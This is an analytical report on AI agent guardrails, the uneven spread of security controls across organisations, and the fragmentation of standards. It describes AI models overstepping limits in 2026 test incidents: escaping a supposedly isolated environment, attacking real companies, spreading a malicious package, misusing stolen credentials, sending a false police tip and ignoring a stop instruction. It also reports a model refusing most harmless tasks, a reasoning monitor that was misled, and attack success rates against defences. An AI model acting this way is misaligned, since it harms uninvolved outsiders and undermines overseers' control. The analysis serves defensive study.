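| Model training | Planning; reading outside material | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded across 13 models | New attacks, especially over many tries |
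| Filters and classifiers | Reading outside material; tool call | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands | Attacks adapted to the filter; harmful actions that look normal |
| CaMeL | Planning; reading outside material; tool call | 0 of 629 attacks succeeded, with 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed | False data within an approved plan, if no policy covers it |
| Sandboxing | Tool call; authority over files and networks | No comparable rate | Wrong settings; misuse of access that the sandbox permits |
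| Human approval | Planning; tool call | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Habit, fatigue and requests that leave out the important fact |

Sandboxing has no success rate because it is not designed to recognise attacks, and most of its risk comes from how it is configured. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance.

Combining guardrails helps most when they fail for different reasons. A second classifier may miss the same attack as the first, but a limit in the payment service does not depend on recognising an attack. None of the five guardrails in the table protects the last two links, the receiving service and the record with redress.

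Two of the guardrails with the best recent results are available to individuals without an administrator. Model training protects consumer and business customers alike, and Anthropic has turned on its classifier by default for personal plans. Wider access to the other guardrails would help individuals less than one might expect from a list of features. More approval requests could make the woman less careful, and she may not know how to choose the settings a sandbox would need. CaMeL could stop the false payment, but only by making her do the part of the errand that she wanted to delegate.

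### What laboratory rates leave out

A person's yearly risk depends on how many hostile messages her agent reads, how often those messages succeed, and how much harm each success does. Experiments measure only how often attacks succeed, and under unusual conditions. In Gray Swan's late-2025 competition on hidden instructions, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and say they don't measure how often attacks happen in the real world. They did not study attacks that develop over several turns.

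Even a low success rate can add up over many messages. If each hostile message had a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the chances were independent, 100 messages would give about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. The repeated trials from January 2025 suggest that the real chance grows more slowly, because some attacks keep failing. Nobody can tell from a competition how many such messages a household's agent will receive in a year.

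Models may also behave differently in a test. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 97 harmless tasks with no attack present, it refused 52 of them. The researchers suspect that the model associated the well-known test environment with attacks and became cautious. A model that reacts this way could appear both safer and less useful in tests than it is in real use.

The simulated banks in these experiments do not delay suspicious transfers or refund customers, so an attack that succeeds in a test may cause no loss at a real bank. The loss may also be larger than in the test if the agent's reply hides what happened and the customer doesn't check her account for a month.

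## What incidents with deployed and tested agents show

Incidents outside the laboratory show who bears the losses when an agent's guardrails fail and how long people take to notice the failure. The best-documented cases of 2026 involve two leading AI developers, a specialist evaluator of AI models, a police department and people with personal accounts, and several of the victims had never deployed an agent.

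### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

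Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic had misunderstood the set-up with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. The prompt also put no limits on where Claude could search.

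In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application.

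Anthropic had guardrails for this behaviour but left them off to measure what the models could do alone. That made the isolated network the main guardrail, and nobody had checked it carefully or monitored the logs in real time. In a September follow-up, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three attacks, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. An ordinary subscriber's session can therefore have more guardrails than Anthropic's own tests did.

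Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had noted in July that the research model stopped by itself once it concluded its target was real, but in most of the re-runs it kept attacking.

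The planning link and the sandbox both failed, and the two failures need different guardrails. A working network boundary would have stopped Claude regardless of its reasoning about its surroundings. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning is less reliable. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this type would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

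In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Isolation would not have helped because the institute had given the model this access deliberately.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes voluntary incident practices that address such failures, but the agencies published them only in October. An earlier standard probably wouldn't have made much difference to Anthropic's tests, because security engineers have long known that someone should check whether a sealed network is really sealed.

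The organisations that Claude attacked had poor security in places, including weak passwords and services that required no login. OpenAI's models used a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, according to Modal's chief technology officer (quoted in Willison, 2026). Better security would have helped these organisations, but they had not chosen to use the agents and had no settings to restrict them.

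### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, an automated test at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and included a form for tips. Claude sent the Philadelphia police a message written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description near the scene. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page didn't describe a suspect.

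The failure began with Anthropic's instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending destructive content. They did not rule out sending forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but the effect on the police was the same.

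A more complete instruction might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Anthropic asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted several times because it predicted one more confirmation page. A harness that blocks submissions would have worked regardless of the model's prediction. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also built tools that automatically detect and block such behaviour, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

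The police department that received the tip did better than the agent's developer, because its system flagged the tip as spam and kept it from reaching investigators. Officials have not explained why the system did so, and the department still could not tell that an AI model had written the message. If Claude had signed its request under the Web Bot Auth drafts, the site could have recognised Anthropic as the operator and refused the submission, or the police could have called the company the next morning. MCP's advice to ask the user before a sensitive operation would not have helped, because this was an automated test with no user to ask.

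### Stolen keys at METR and OpenCode

In March, attackers used a flaw in a login check to get into a server that a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was running personally. They prompted an agent there to reveal an API key to one of METR's accounts and used the key for three weeks, according to MSSP Alert. An API key is a long password that lets a program use a company's AI models and bills the key's owner, and anyone who copies it can usually use it too. The stolen use came to $600,000, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*.

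METR missed the theft even though it understands AI agents about as well as any organisation does. Anthropic has since engaged it to investigate the test incidents. METR (2026) writes that its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing and produce many odd errors, so the extra activity did not stand out. Its dashboard did not show all users when the provider was refusing requests. METR had the credits for free, so no large bill alerted it to the theft, and keys of that type did not allow a spending limit.

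The agent could read a credential that it had no need to show anyone, and METR's records did not make the misuse visible. Least privilege addresses the first problem, and NIST's later advice on short-lived tokens would have reduced the damage. But neither MCP nor OAuth requires a model provider to offer a spending cap. A cap would have limited the loss to a set amount even if nobody was monitoring the agent.

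OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a similar problem on a larger scale in October. Its Console service lets a team share access to AI models and stores the team's keys centrally, so members never handle them. On the night of October 16, intruders got into an old system that OpenCode was about to shut down. The company told affected users the next day that their keys might have leaked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. It said 1.4 per cent of Console users were affected.

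Individual users soon reported charges for requests they had never made. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* describes one person with about $450 of unexplained use, another with more than $700 and a third with $1,700. A key removed from the Console still worked at OpenAI or Anthropic until someone revoked it there.

Central key storage is an administrator control that organisations have and individuals often lack, but in this case it was the weak point. The breach did not expose keys that people kept only in the OpenCode program on their own computers. Storing keys centrally stops a careless employee from leaking one, but it also gives a thief many keys in one place.

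UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* reports that Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, OpenAI returned credits that the attackers had used, and OpenCode said it was reimbursing unauthorised charges. The article also says that when OpenCode's staff used AI agents to analyse the attackers' code, safety filters caused the models to refuse. The work went better once OpenAI admitted OpenCode to a programme for verified defenders.

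### Disputed charges on personal accounts

In July, a man in the San Francisco Bay Area reported about $315 of unauthorised charges connected with his Claude account. His bank had flagged them. He traced them to a "skill", an add-on that extends what an agent can do, and believed it had used his stored payment details to make purchases. Anthropic believed someone had compromised his device and that the Claude app was not at fault, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Account Hacked* (2026).

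Which link failed depends on whose explanation is right. If the skill made the purchases, the agent had accepted a tool from an untrustworthy source and given it authority to spend. If the device was compromised, ordinary malware could have made them without any agent. To settle the question, he would need a record of which program used his card, and consumer plans offer far less of this kind of logging than Enterprise plans do. In either case, a signed payment mandate might have prevented the charges, provided that whatever made them could not access the signing key.

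OpenClaw also accepts add-on skills, and a hostile one could access much of what the owner's computer account can, unless the owner has turned on OpenClaw's sandbox. An OpenClaw owner in the same dispute could argue only with the volunteers who maintain the software and whoever wrote the skill, because there is no vendor.

Thieves have also taken over Claude accounts without using an agent or knowing the password. Malware on a victim's computer copies the active session, the stored proof that the person has logged in. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* describes how the thieves then use up the victim's paid allowance. They can also run up extra charges if the victim has turned on usage credits or automatic reloads. Leaving automatic reloads off is probably the easiest spending limit for many households to set.

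### The breach reported in Spain

In September, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach in which an AI agent carried out the attack. The agent searched for weaknesses, logged in, and found a flaw that let it change personal data and open invoices, according to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*.

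The agency stresses that its information comes only from the affected organisation and still needs analysis. It has not named the model and cautions that the use of a well-known model does not mean its provider was compromised.

This agent did what its user, the attacker, wanted. The AEPD says a third party used it as an instrument, though Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* describes it as having gone rogue. Approval prompts, plan review and spending limits protect users from their own agents, so they don't help when the user is the attacker. The relevant guardrails are the model provider's checks for misuse and the victim's own security.

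Existing rules covered what happens after such an attack better than the attack itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations to report many personal data breaches to a regulator, which is why the case is public. The AEPD had published 81 pages of guidance on agents in February, but the law firm Alston & Bird explains that it was meant for companies that design or use them. An organisation with no agents of its own had little reason to read it. Francisco Pérez Bes, the agency's deputy director, now wants organisations to include attacks by agents in their risk analyses and to review their response times, according to Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026). He also warns that an agent using an account with more permissions than it needs can move through several services before anyone notices.

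### How long detection took

| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest known test incident | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic's other three test incidents | From April | July 24 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| False tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | Anthropic, in a review of transcripts |
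| METR's stolen key | March | After about three weeks of misuse | METR |
| OpenCode's stolen keys | October 16 | By October 17 | OpenCode, and users who saw the charges |

Anthropic, one of the best-resourced organisations, was the slowest to detect an incident. It took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The two companies Anthropic could reach after the July review had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems.

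OpenCode's users found out much faster, partly because they were paying. A spending alert or a call from the bank is a crude guardrail, but it requires no knowledge of AI. METR lacked this guardrail because its credits were free. It only catches harm that costs the account holder money, so it would miss an agent sending a false tip or copying a stranger's database.

Some receiving services also reacted quickly, without needing to identify the sender as an agent. The software library's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, and the police spam filter caught the tip.

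### Gaps in the public record

Public knowledge of these incidents depends heavily on who chose to look. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and its initial search missed the January case. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* notes that outside reports give a higher number of sites compromised by OpenAI's agents than the company does. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic kept most of the organisations in its October report anonymous, partly at their request. Anonymity protects systems with unrepaired flaws but makes the account harder to check. These cases can't show whose agents are safest, because a developer that searches thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither.

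Few incident reports give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's do, but the totals are easy to misuse. Six runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500. For its September report, Anthropic searched some 481 million transcripts and found seven such runs (including the January one), about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because the wider search included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An agent that rarely behaves badly overall can still do so very often in a particular situation. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's newer models did so roughly 30 per cent of the time.

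The Spanish case does not show how often agents carry out attacks either. The AEPD received 518 breach notifications in June alone (AEPD, 2026), and it says that one report of an attack by an agent does not establish a trend. Other victims may not have known that an agent attacked them.

Counts of "AI incidents" also mix very different events. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that classes the theft of Claude sessions as an AI incident, although the model did nothing wrong. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) labels both its summary and its reasons for the classification "AI generated". The monitor also includes a breach at Zeabur, a Taiwanese cloud platform, that exposed customers' API keys much as OpenCode's did (OECD, *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses*, 2026).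 Both cases caused losses that a better-behaved agent would not have prevented.

None of the cases above involved hidden text like that in the plumber's invoice, even though such text is a major focus of standards and experiments. Such attacks may be rarer than the experiments imply. They may also go unreported, because a payment that an agent makes with its user's permission looks normal to the bank.

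Incidents are least visible when people run agents at home. Ghaffary reports that the White House said in October it was requiring AI companies to notify the parties their models affect, and the GDPR's reporting duty does not apply to purely personal or household activity. Neither rule requires an OpenClaw owner to tell anyone when the agent deletes the wrong files or damages a stranger's website. If the woman's agent paid the thief, the payment would become public only if she noticed it, suspected the agent and told someone who publishes such reports.

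## Why guardrails are concentrated and standards fragmented

The thousand-employee company has more control over its agents than the woman with the plumber's invoice, and no single document covers the whole path her payment takes. Both patterns predate AI agents. Economists and security specialists have offered several explanations, and some of them can now be checked against recent surveys.

### The cost per user

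Much of the work of protecting an agent is the same however many people use it. Someone has to choose the permitted apps, write the payment rules, test the sandbox and read the logs. Suppose this costs a hypothetical but modest $60,000 a year in setup and staff time. That comes to $6 per person with 10,000 users and $6,000 per person with ten. The woman would have to pay the whole $60,000 herself to protect a $240-a-year subscription.

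The real difference is smaller, because some costs rise with the number of users. A licence at $15 per user per month, the price of Microsoft's Agent 365, would bring the two figures to $186 and $6,180. A company with 10,000 employees also has more systems that an agent could damage, so its setup would cost more than a ten-person firm's.

Small firms can share the cost of an expert by hiring an outside provider. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry, found that 64 per cent of firms with 10 to 49 employees and 70 per cent of those with 50 to 249 do this. The share is 44 per cent among firms with fewer than ten employees and about as low among large firms, probably because large firms employ their own specialists. In about four in ten large firms, the person most responsible for cyber security was an IT director or another member of the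 IT staff. In the smallest firms it was usually the owner or a senior manager, and only 3 per cent gave the responsibility to someone in an IT role.

Levy reports in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* that fewer than 35,000 of the world's roughly 359 million businesses employ a chief information security officer. He runs Sophos, which sells security services to companies without one. The comparison exaggerates the shortage, since a great many of those businesses are too small to have executives at all. But he is right that most security advice is written for people whose job is to act on it.

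### What buyers cannot see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers offer only the price of an average car, so owners of good cars stop selling. Levy thinks the market for security products works this way, and that AI makes the problem worse by making the products harder to understand.

The woman has the same problem when she chooses an agent. She can compare prices and features, but she can't see which agent is more likely to resist hidden text in an invoice, so a vendor that spends heavily on that resistance will struggle to charge her for it. A large company can hire testers or demand an audit before it buys.

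The British survey supports part of this account. When buying software, 69 per cent of large businesses considered cyber security "to a large extent", compared with 22 per cent of businesses overall. Another 38 per cent of all businesses did not treat it as a major concern because they bought from established companies. Doing the same may work fairly well for agents, since the biggest developers disclosed the most about safety in the AI Agent Index.

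Better information would not always be enough. One medium-sized wholesaler told DSIT's interviewers that, while installing a new customer database, it had pointed out the lack of multi-factor authentication, but the firm adopted the product anyway.

### Harm to outsiders and pressure from customers

A company has less reason to prevent harm when someone else suffers it. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the American retailer Target. Thieves hacked a small heating and air-conditioning contractor, used its access to reach Target's cash registers, and stole the card details of millions of shoppers. The contractor could not have recovered the cost of protecting those shoppers through its own sales. Security specialist Wendy Nather compares insecurity to pollution, according to Jisc's summary of one of her talks. The organisations that Claude broke into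 during Anthropic's tests were outsiders too, like Target's shoppers.

This explains why there might be too few guardrails everywhere, including in large companies, but not why large companies have more of them. That difference depends on who can put pressure on whom.

Large customers can require their suppliers to improve. In the British survey, 41 per cent of large businesses required suppliers to hold some security certificate, up from 21 per cent a year earlier, compared with only 11 per cent of all businesses. A small technology firm told interviewers it was looking into Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic controls, "purely because clients are asking for it". Others said they needed it to get affordable insurance. By late 2025, 35 per cent of large businesses held the certificate, compared with 12 per cent of small ones.

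Contracts and audits of this kind bind businesses. No client sends the woman a security questionnaire, and if she sent one to the maker of her agent, she could not expect an answer.

The law can put pressure on companies on behalf of people who have no bargaining power. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that cash machine fraud had shown this. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was wrong, while British banks could often leave the customer to prove the fraud. Anderson wrote that American banks spent less on security than European ones but used the money more effectively. If he was right, a customer's protection depends at least as much on who bears the loss as on the bank's security budget.

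### The security poverty line

Nather introduced the term "security poverty line" in 2011. In Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023), she defines it as "the line below which an organization cannot be effectively protected". Organisations below it lack some combination of money, expertise, capability and influence.

Capability is the least obvious of these. Nather's example is that an organisation cannot put controls on a network it does not run. Similarly, the woman cannot add a payment cap to someone else's harness, while her neighbour can add one to OpenClaw. Influence means being able to change what suppliers and partners do, and neither she nor her neighbour has much influence over a bank or a model developer.

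The four lacks also explain why supplying only one of the missing resources often fails. Nather regards open-source tools as a possible alternative to expensive products, but warns that many organisations can't afford the expertise to run them. The free sandboxes for agents have the same problem.

An organization's size only roughly predicts whether it falls below the line. Levy describes global companies below it because acquisitions left them with a tangle of systems, and 200-person manufacturers above it. Herr and colleagues cite a 2019 US Senate report that found serious underinvestment in security at eight federal agencies.

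The security poverty line is hard to measure against because Nather's definition sets no threshold. In a 2019 survey by the security company Duo, which Herr and colleagues also cite, 36 per cent of small and medium-sized British firms placed themselves below it. The firms were judging their own security, and Duo sells security products. Nather also developed the idea for organisations. A household has far fewer systems to protect, so a single well-designed product could lift it above the line.

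### Surveys of small and large organisations

If fixed costs were the main cause of concentration, controls on AI should become more common as organisations grow. The table compares DSIT's results with surveys by Gradient Flow (2025), the World Economic Forum (2026) and Deloitte (2026), and with McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) and Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026).

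| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Flow | 351, recruited through newsletters, partners and advertising | Pacific AI, an AI governance company | 48% monitor AI systems in production; 9% of small companies do |
| World Economic Forum | 804 leaders in 92 countries | The Forum itself | 46% of small organisations lack cyber expertise; 29% of large ones do |
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses, chosen at random | UK government | 24% of firms using or considering AI have security practices for it |
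| Kiteworks | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | Kiteworks, which sells data security products | 21% have a kill switch for AI; the largest firms are the least likely to reach the top tier |
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations | McKinsey, a consultancy | About 30% reach level three of four for agent controls; the biggest spenders score higher |
| Deloitte | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries | Deloitte, a consultancy | 21% have mature governance of agents |

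The widest gap, in monitoring (9 per cent against 48), is also among the least reliable. Only 30 per cent of all the organisations surveyed had put generative AI into production, so many of the small ones may have had nothing to monitor. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap* (2025), a blog post about the survey, nonetheless infers that over 90 per cent of small businesses have no idea what their AI systems are doing. MultiLingual's *Pacific AI Releases 2025 AI Governance Survey Results* (2025) confirms that monitoring was rarer in small companies, and dates the fieldwork to April and May 2025.

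DSIT has the best sample, and its figures on ordinary security show a steep difference by size. The smallest firms, with fewer than ten employees, are compared here with those that have 250 or more:

- 43 per cent of the smallest firms require two-factor authentication for at least some access, against 90 per cent of large firms.
- 21 per cent have a formal plan for responding to incidents, against 76 per cent.
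- 14 per cent trained staff in the past year, against 84 per cent.

Agents depend on these general-purpose controls. Two-factor authentication makes it harder for a thief to take over the account an agent runs under, and a response plan names someone who can shut the agent down. The 24 per cent figure for AI practices, however, combines firms of all sizes. Large firms are also more exposed, since 45 per cent had adopted AI tools, compared with 21 per cent of businesses overall.

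However, Kiteworks' 2026 survey found that global enterprises were less likely than any other size group to reach its top tier, despite having the largest security budgets. Kiteworks attributes this partly to large companies' complexity and older systems. The 459 respondents were divided among several size groups, so a few answers could change the ranking, and the top tier is based on Kiteworks' own scoring system. Still, the finding fits the incidents at METR and Anthropic, where skilled staff missed misuse for weeks or months.

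McKinsey found that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI had better controls. The spending may have improved the controls, or companies that already take AI seriously may spend more on everything connected with it. Either way, few small firms could spend that much.

In the surveys, most organisations do not have strong controls on AI. According to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*, most of the companies lack clear boundaries on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. The World Economic Forum found that about a third of organisations had no process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. A large company can buy far more guardrails than an individual can, but it often doesn't use them.

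Most of these samples also lean towards people in senior or specialist jobs. AB magazine (2026) describes the Forum's respondents as executives, academics, and cyber security leaders from civil society and the public sector. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of respondents to another McKinsey survey, from May and June 2026, worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. DSIT warns that many security surveys leave out organisations with fewer than 50 employees, which are the overwhelming majority. Its own survey excludes sole traders, and none of the six surveys covers households.

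The figures may also date quickly. insideHPC's *Study* (2025) reports research in which the share of businesses that control AI use through formal processes rose from 15 to 47 per cent between February and October 2025. Even if part of that rise came from differences between samples, a survey from early 2025 is weak evidence about late 2026.

### One default for millions of people

Fixed costs can also favour individuals when a vendor spreads them across many subscribers. If a vendor with 10 million subscribers spends $60,000 on a guardrail and switches it on for everyone, the cost is 0.6 cents per subscriber. Even a $10 million guardrail would cost only $1 each. Subscribers do not need an administrator or have to know that the guardrail exists.

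Vendors already do this when they train a model to resist injection or turn on a guardrail by default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's classifier. A vendor can also use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. Levy presents this as the main advantage of a shared defence. His company sells one, but the reasoning applies to any provider that can see many accounts.

Cost therefore explains why guardrails that each customer has to configure are concentrated in large organisations, but not why vendors withhold guardrails they have already built. The clearest example is the full session record, which only Enterprise customers can get. Giving everyone these records would add storage and support costs. Vendors may also reserve them for Enterprise customers because detailed controls give large customers a reason to pay more, though no vendor has said so. Herr and colleagues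 object to this kind of pricing and want large technology companies to give small firms the most secure versions of their products at no extra cost.

Other guardrails cannot become defaults because they depend on facts about the user. A vendor can make its agent ask before paying any new account, but the vendor doesn't know which account belongs to Harris Plumbing. If a strict default blocks too many legitimate payments, people may also switch it off or choose another agent.

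Default settings spread mistakes as efficiently as protection. A vendor that loosens a default puts millions of people at risk at once, most of whom will never look at the setting, while an administrator who loosens a setting at one company puts only that company at risk.

### Causes of fragmentation

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) refers to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. Companies often do not know which to follow, or whom to hire to check that they comply. A new standard entrenches the faults of existing rules if it copies them and adds to the confusion if it departs from them.

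In SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, Elad Schulman, head of the security company Lasso, complains that existing documents lack even a shared definition of AI. He thinks a universal standard is well within reach and only inertia stands in the way. That seems too optimistic, because several other obstacles are visible in the standards and products.

There is direct evidence that the technology changes faster than standards bodies can work. ISO/IEC 42001 is older than most of today's agents, NIST's overlay for agents is late, and the MCP maintainers replaced large parts of their protocol within a year. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, though, because MCP was only about a year old when most of the agents in the AI Agent Index supported it. Competing companies agreed quickly on how agents connect to tools, but in the same years they failed to agree on how to pass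 a user's spending limit to a bank.

Developers have a more immediate reason to adopt MCP than a standard format for spending limits. An agent that supports MCP can use every existing MCP server right away. A spending-limit format is useless until both harness makers and banks support it, and much of the benefit then goes to customers who would otherwise have lost money. This explanation is inferred from who benefits, but it accounts for a difference in adoption that the speed of development does not explain.

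The AI Agent Index also documents that the links have different owners, and a bank that receives a payment request usually has no contract with any of the companies behind the agent. MCP's maintainers can't write rules for the bank, whose regulator doesn't write rules for MCP. Divided ownership makes a single standard difficult but not impossible, since email has shared standards even though it passes between companies that have no contract with one another.

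Commercial rivalry is visible in the standards, but its effect on safety is less certain. In the same month that Google published AP2, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published an Agentic Commerce Protocol. The two protocols have somewhat different purposes, since OpenAI and Stripe's focuses on the checkout between agent and shop. A shop that wants customers from both may still have to support both. However, the rivals share the governance of MCP and A2A, and there is no public evidence that any of them has blocked a common safety requirement.

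National rules differ. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast binding requirements in the EU and China with a largely voluntary approach in the United States, and note that the same system could count as low-risk in one place and high-risk in another. They argue that duplicated assessments burden small firms most. This is plausible for the same reason as the $60,000 example, but they do not estimate the cost. Rules also vary within countries. Faveri and colleagues count about 17 separate AI laws in California alone.

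These differences matter most at the last link, where national law decides whether the woman gets a refund. They do not explain why an MCP call has no standard field for her spending limit, because the protocol is the same in every country.

The lack of agreed safety measurements may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Attack success rates for agents are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the attackers and the setting. Surveys of incidents also differ too much to be measuring the same thing. McKinsey found that about 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident, while Kiteworks found 34 per cent among its best-scoring organisations and 91 per cent among its worst.

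A standard can require a result only if people agree on how to test for it. Without an agreed test, it can require a company to assess its risks and assign responsibility for them, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Wasi and colleagues want common measurements and propose a machine-readable label for AI systems. The label's core measures are bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so an agent could score well on all of them and still send $240 to a thief.

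### How encryption spread across the web

Web encryption once had a similar gap between large and small operators. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, stops outsiders from reading or altering what passes between a browser and a site. To use it, a site needs a certificate showing that it controls its web address. For years, owners generally bought certificates, installed them by hand and had to remember to renew them. Banks and large shops did so, but many owners of small sites did not.

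In December 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates for website encryption. Software on each website's server requested, installed and renewed them automatically. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". The share of pages loaded in Firefox that were encrypted rose from about 40 per cent when the service opened to 81 per cent by February 2020. Let's Encrypt then served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

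Free certificates were one of several causes. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance had made encryption a higher priority, and in 2014 Google had begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results. The free service removed the cost of certificates, automation replaced the expertise, and browser makers had an influence over site owners that no individual visitor had. Together, these three addressed most of what Nather says poorer organisations lack.

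The comparison with agents fails partly because agent safeguards are harder to test. A browser can check a certificate in a fraction of a second and get a clear answer, but no equivalent check can show that an agent will resist hidden text or that a person really approved a payment. Encryption also seldom prevents people from doing what they want, whereas a strict design such as CaMeL blocks many legitimate tasks. Finally, a few browser makers could see whether each site used encryption and warn the visitor, but a bank cannot inspect the harness that sends it a request.

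An encryption certificate shows that a browser has reached a particular address, but not that the site's owner is honest, and fraudulent sites obtain certificates too. Signed requests and short-lived tokens for agents could spread much as certificates did, because software can issue and check them automatically, but they wouldn't show that an agent's operator is honest either.

### How card companies imposed a standard

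Security rules for payment cards were fragmented at first. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies ran separate programmes, so a shop that took several cards had to meet several sets of requirements. In December 2004 the companies aligned their requirements in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers businesses that store, process or transmit card data. In 2006 five card companies set up a joint council to maintain it.

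PCI DSS spread mainly through contracts. Card companies require compliance from the banks that handle payments for shops, and those banks require it from the shops. A shop that fails to comply can be charged fees or lose the ability to take cards, which few shops could survive. Wasi and colleagues describe a similar route for the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. US government purchasing rules made it a common requirement without a treaty.

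The card rules depend partly on a merchant's size. Under Visa's rules, a merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a full annual assessment, while the smallest merchants usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. A shop that hands all its card processing to an approved provider gets a much shorter questionnaire. This encourages small shops to leave the difficult work to a specialist, which can spread the fixed cost over thousands of customers.

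Compliance has still been patchy. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, found that only 27.9 per cent of the organisations it examined maintained full compliance in 2019, down from 55.4 per cent in 2016. Assessors certified Target in September 2013, about two months before thieves got in through its contractor and stole some 40 million card numbers. Wasi and colleagues also warn that standards can shut out small firms when compliance costs more than they can afford, or when dominant companies shape the rules in their own favour.

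PCI DSS shows that commercial rivals can agree on security when they share a loss and control something that everyone needs. No group has that kind of control over the whole agent chain. Card companies could set conditions for agents that pay by card, but an agent can delete files or send a false tip to the police without using their networks. The developers of the few models that run most agents come closer, since they could write requirements into their contracts with harness makers, but they couldn't impose those requirements on the bank or on someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

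Card data is also easier to protect, because a company can identify and secure the machines that hold card numbers. An agent can do harm with any text it reads and any tool it can reach, so there is no comparable list of machines to secure.

The contracts never bound shoppers. US law protects them by limiting a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, so they do not need to understand PCI DSS or configure anything. The limit may not cover the woman with the invoice, because she gave her agent permission to pay and the payment may therefore not count as unauthorised.

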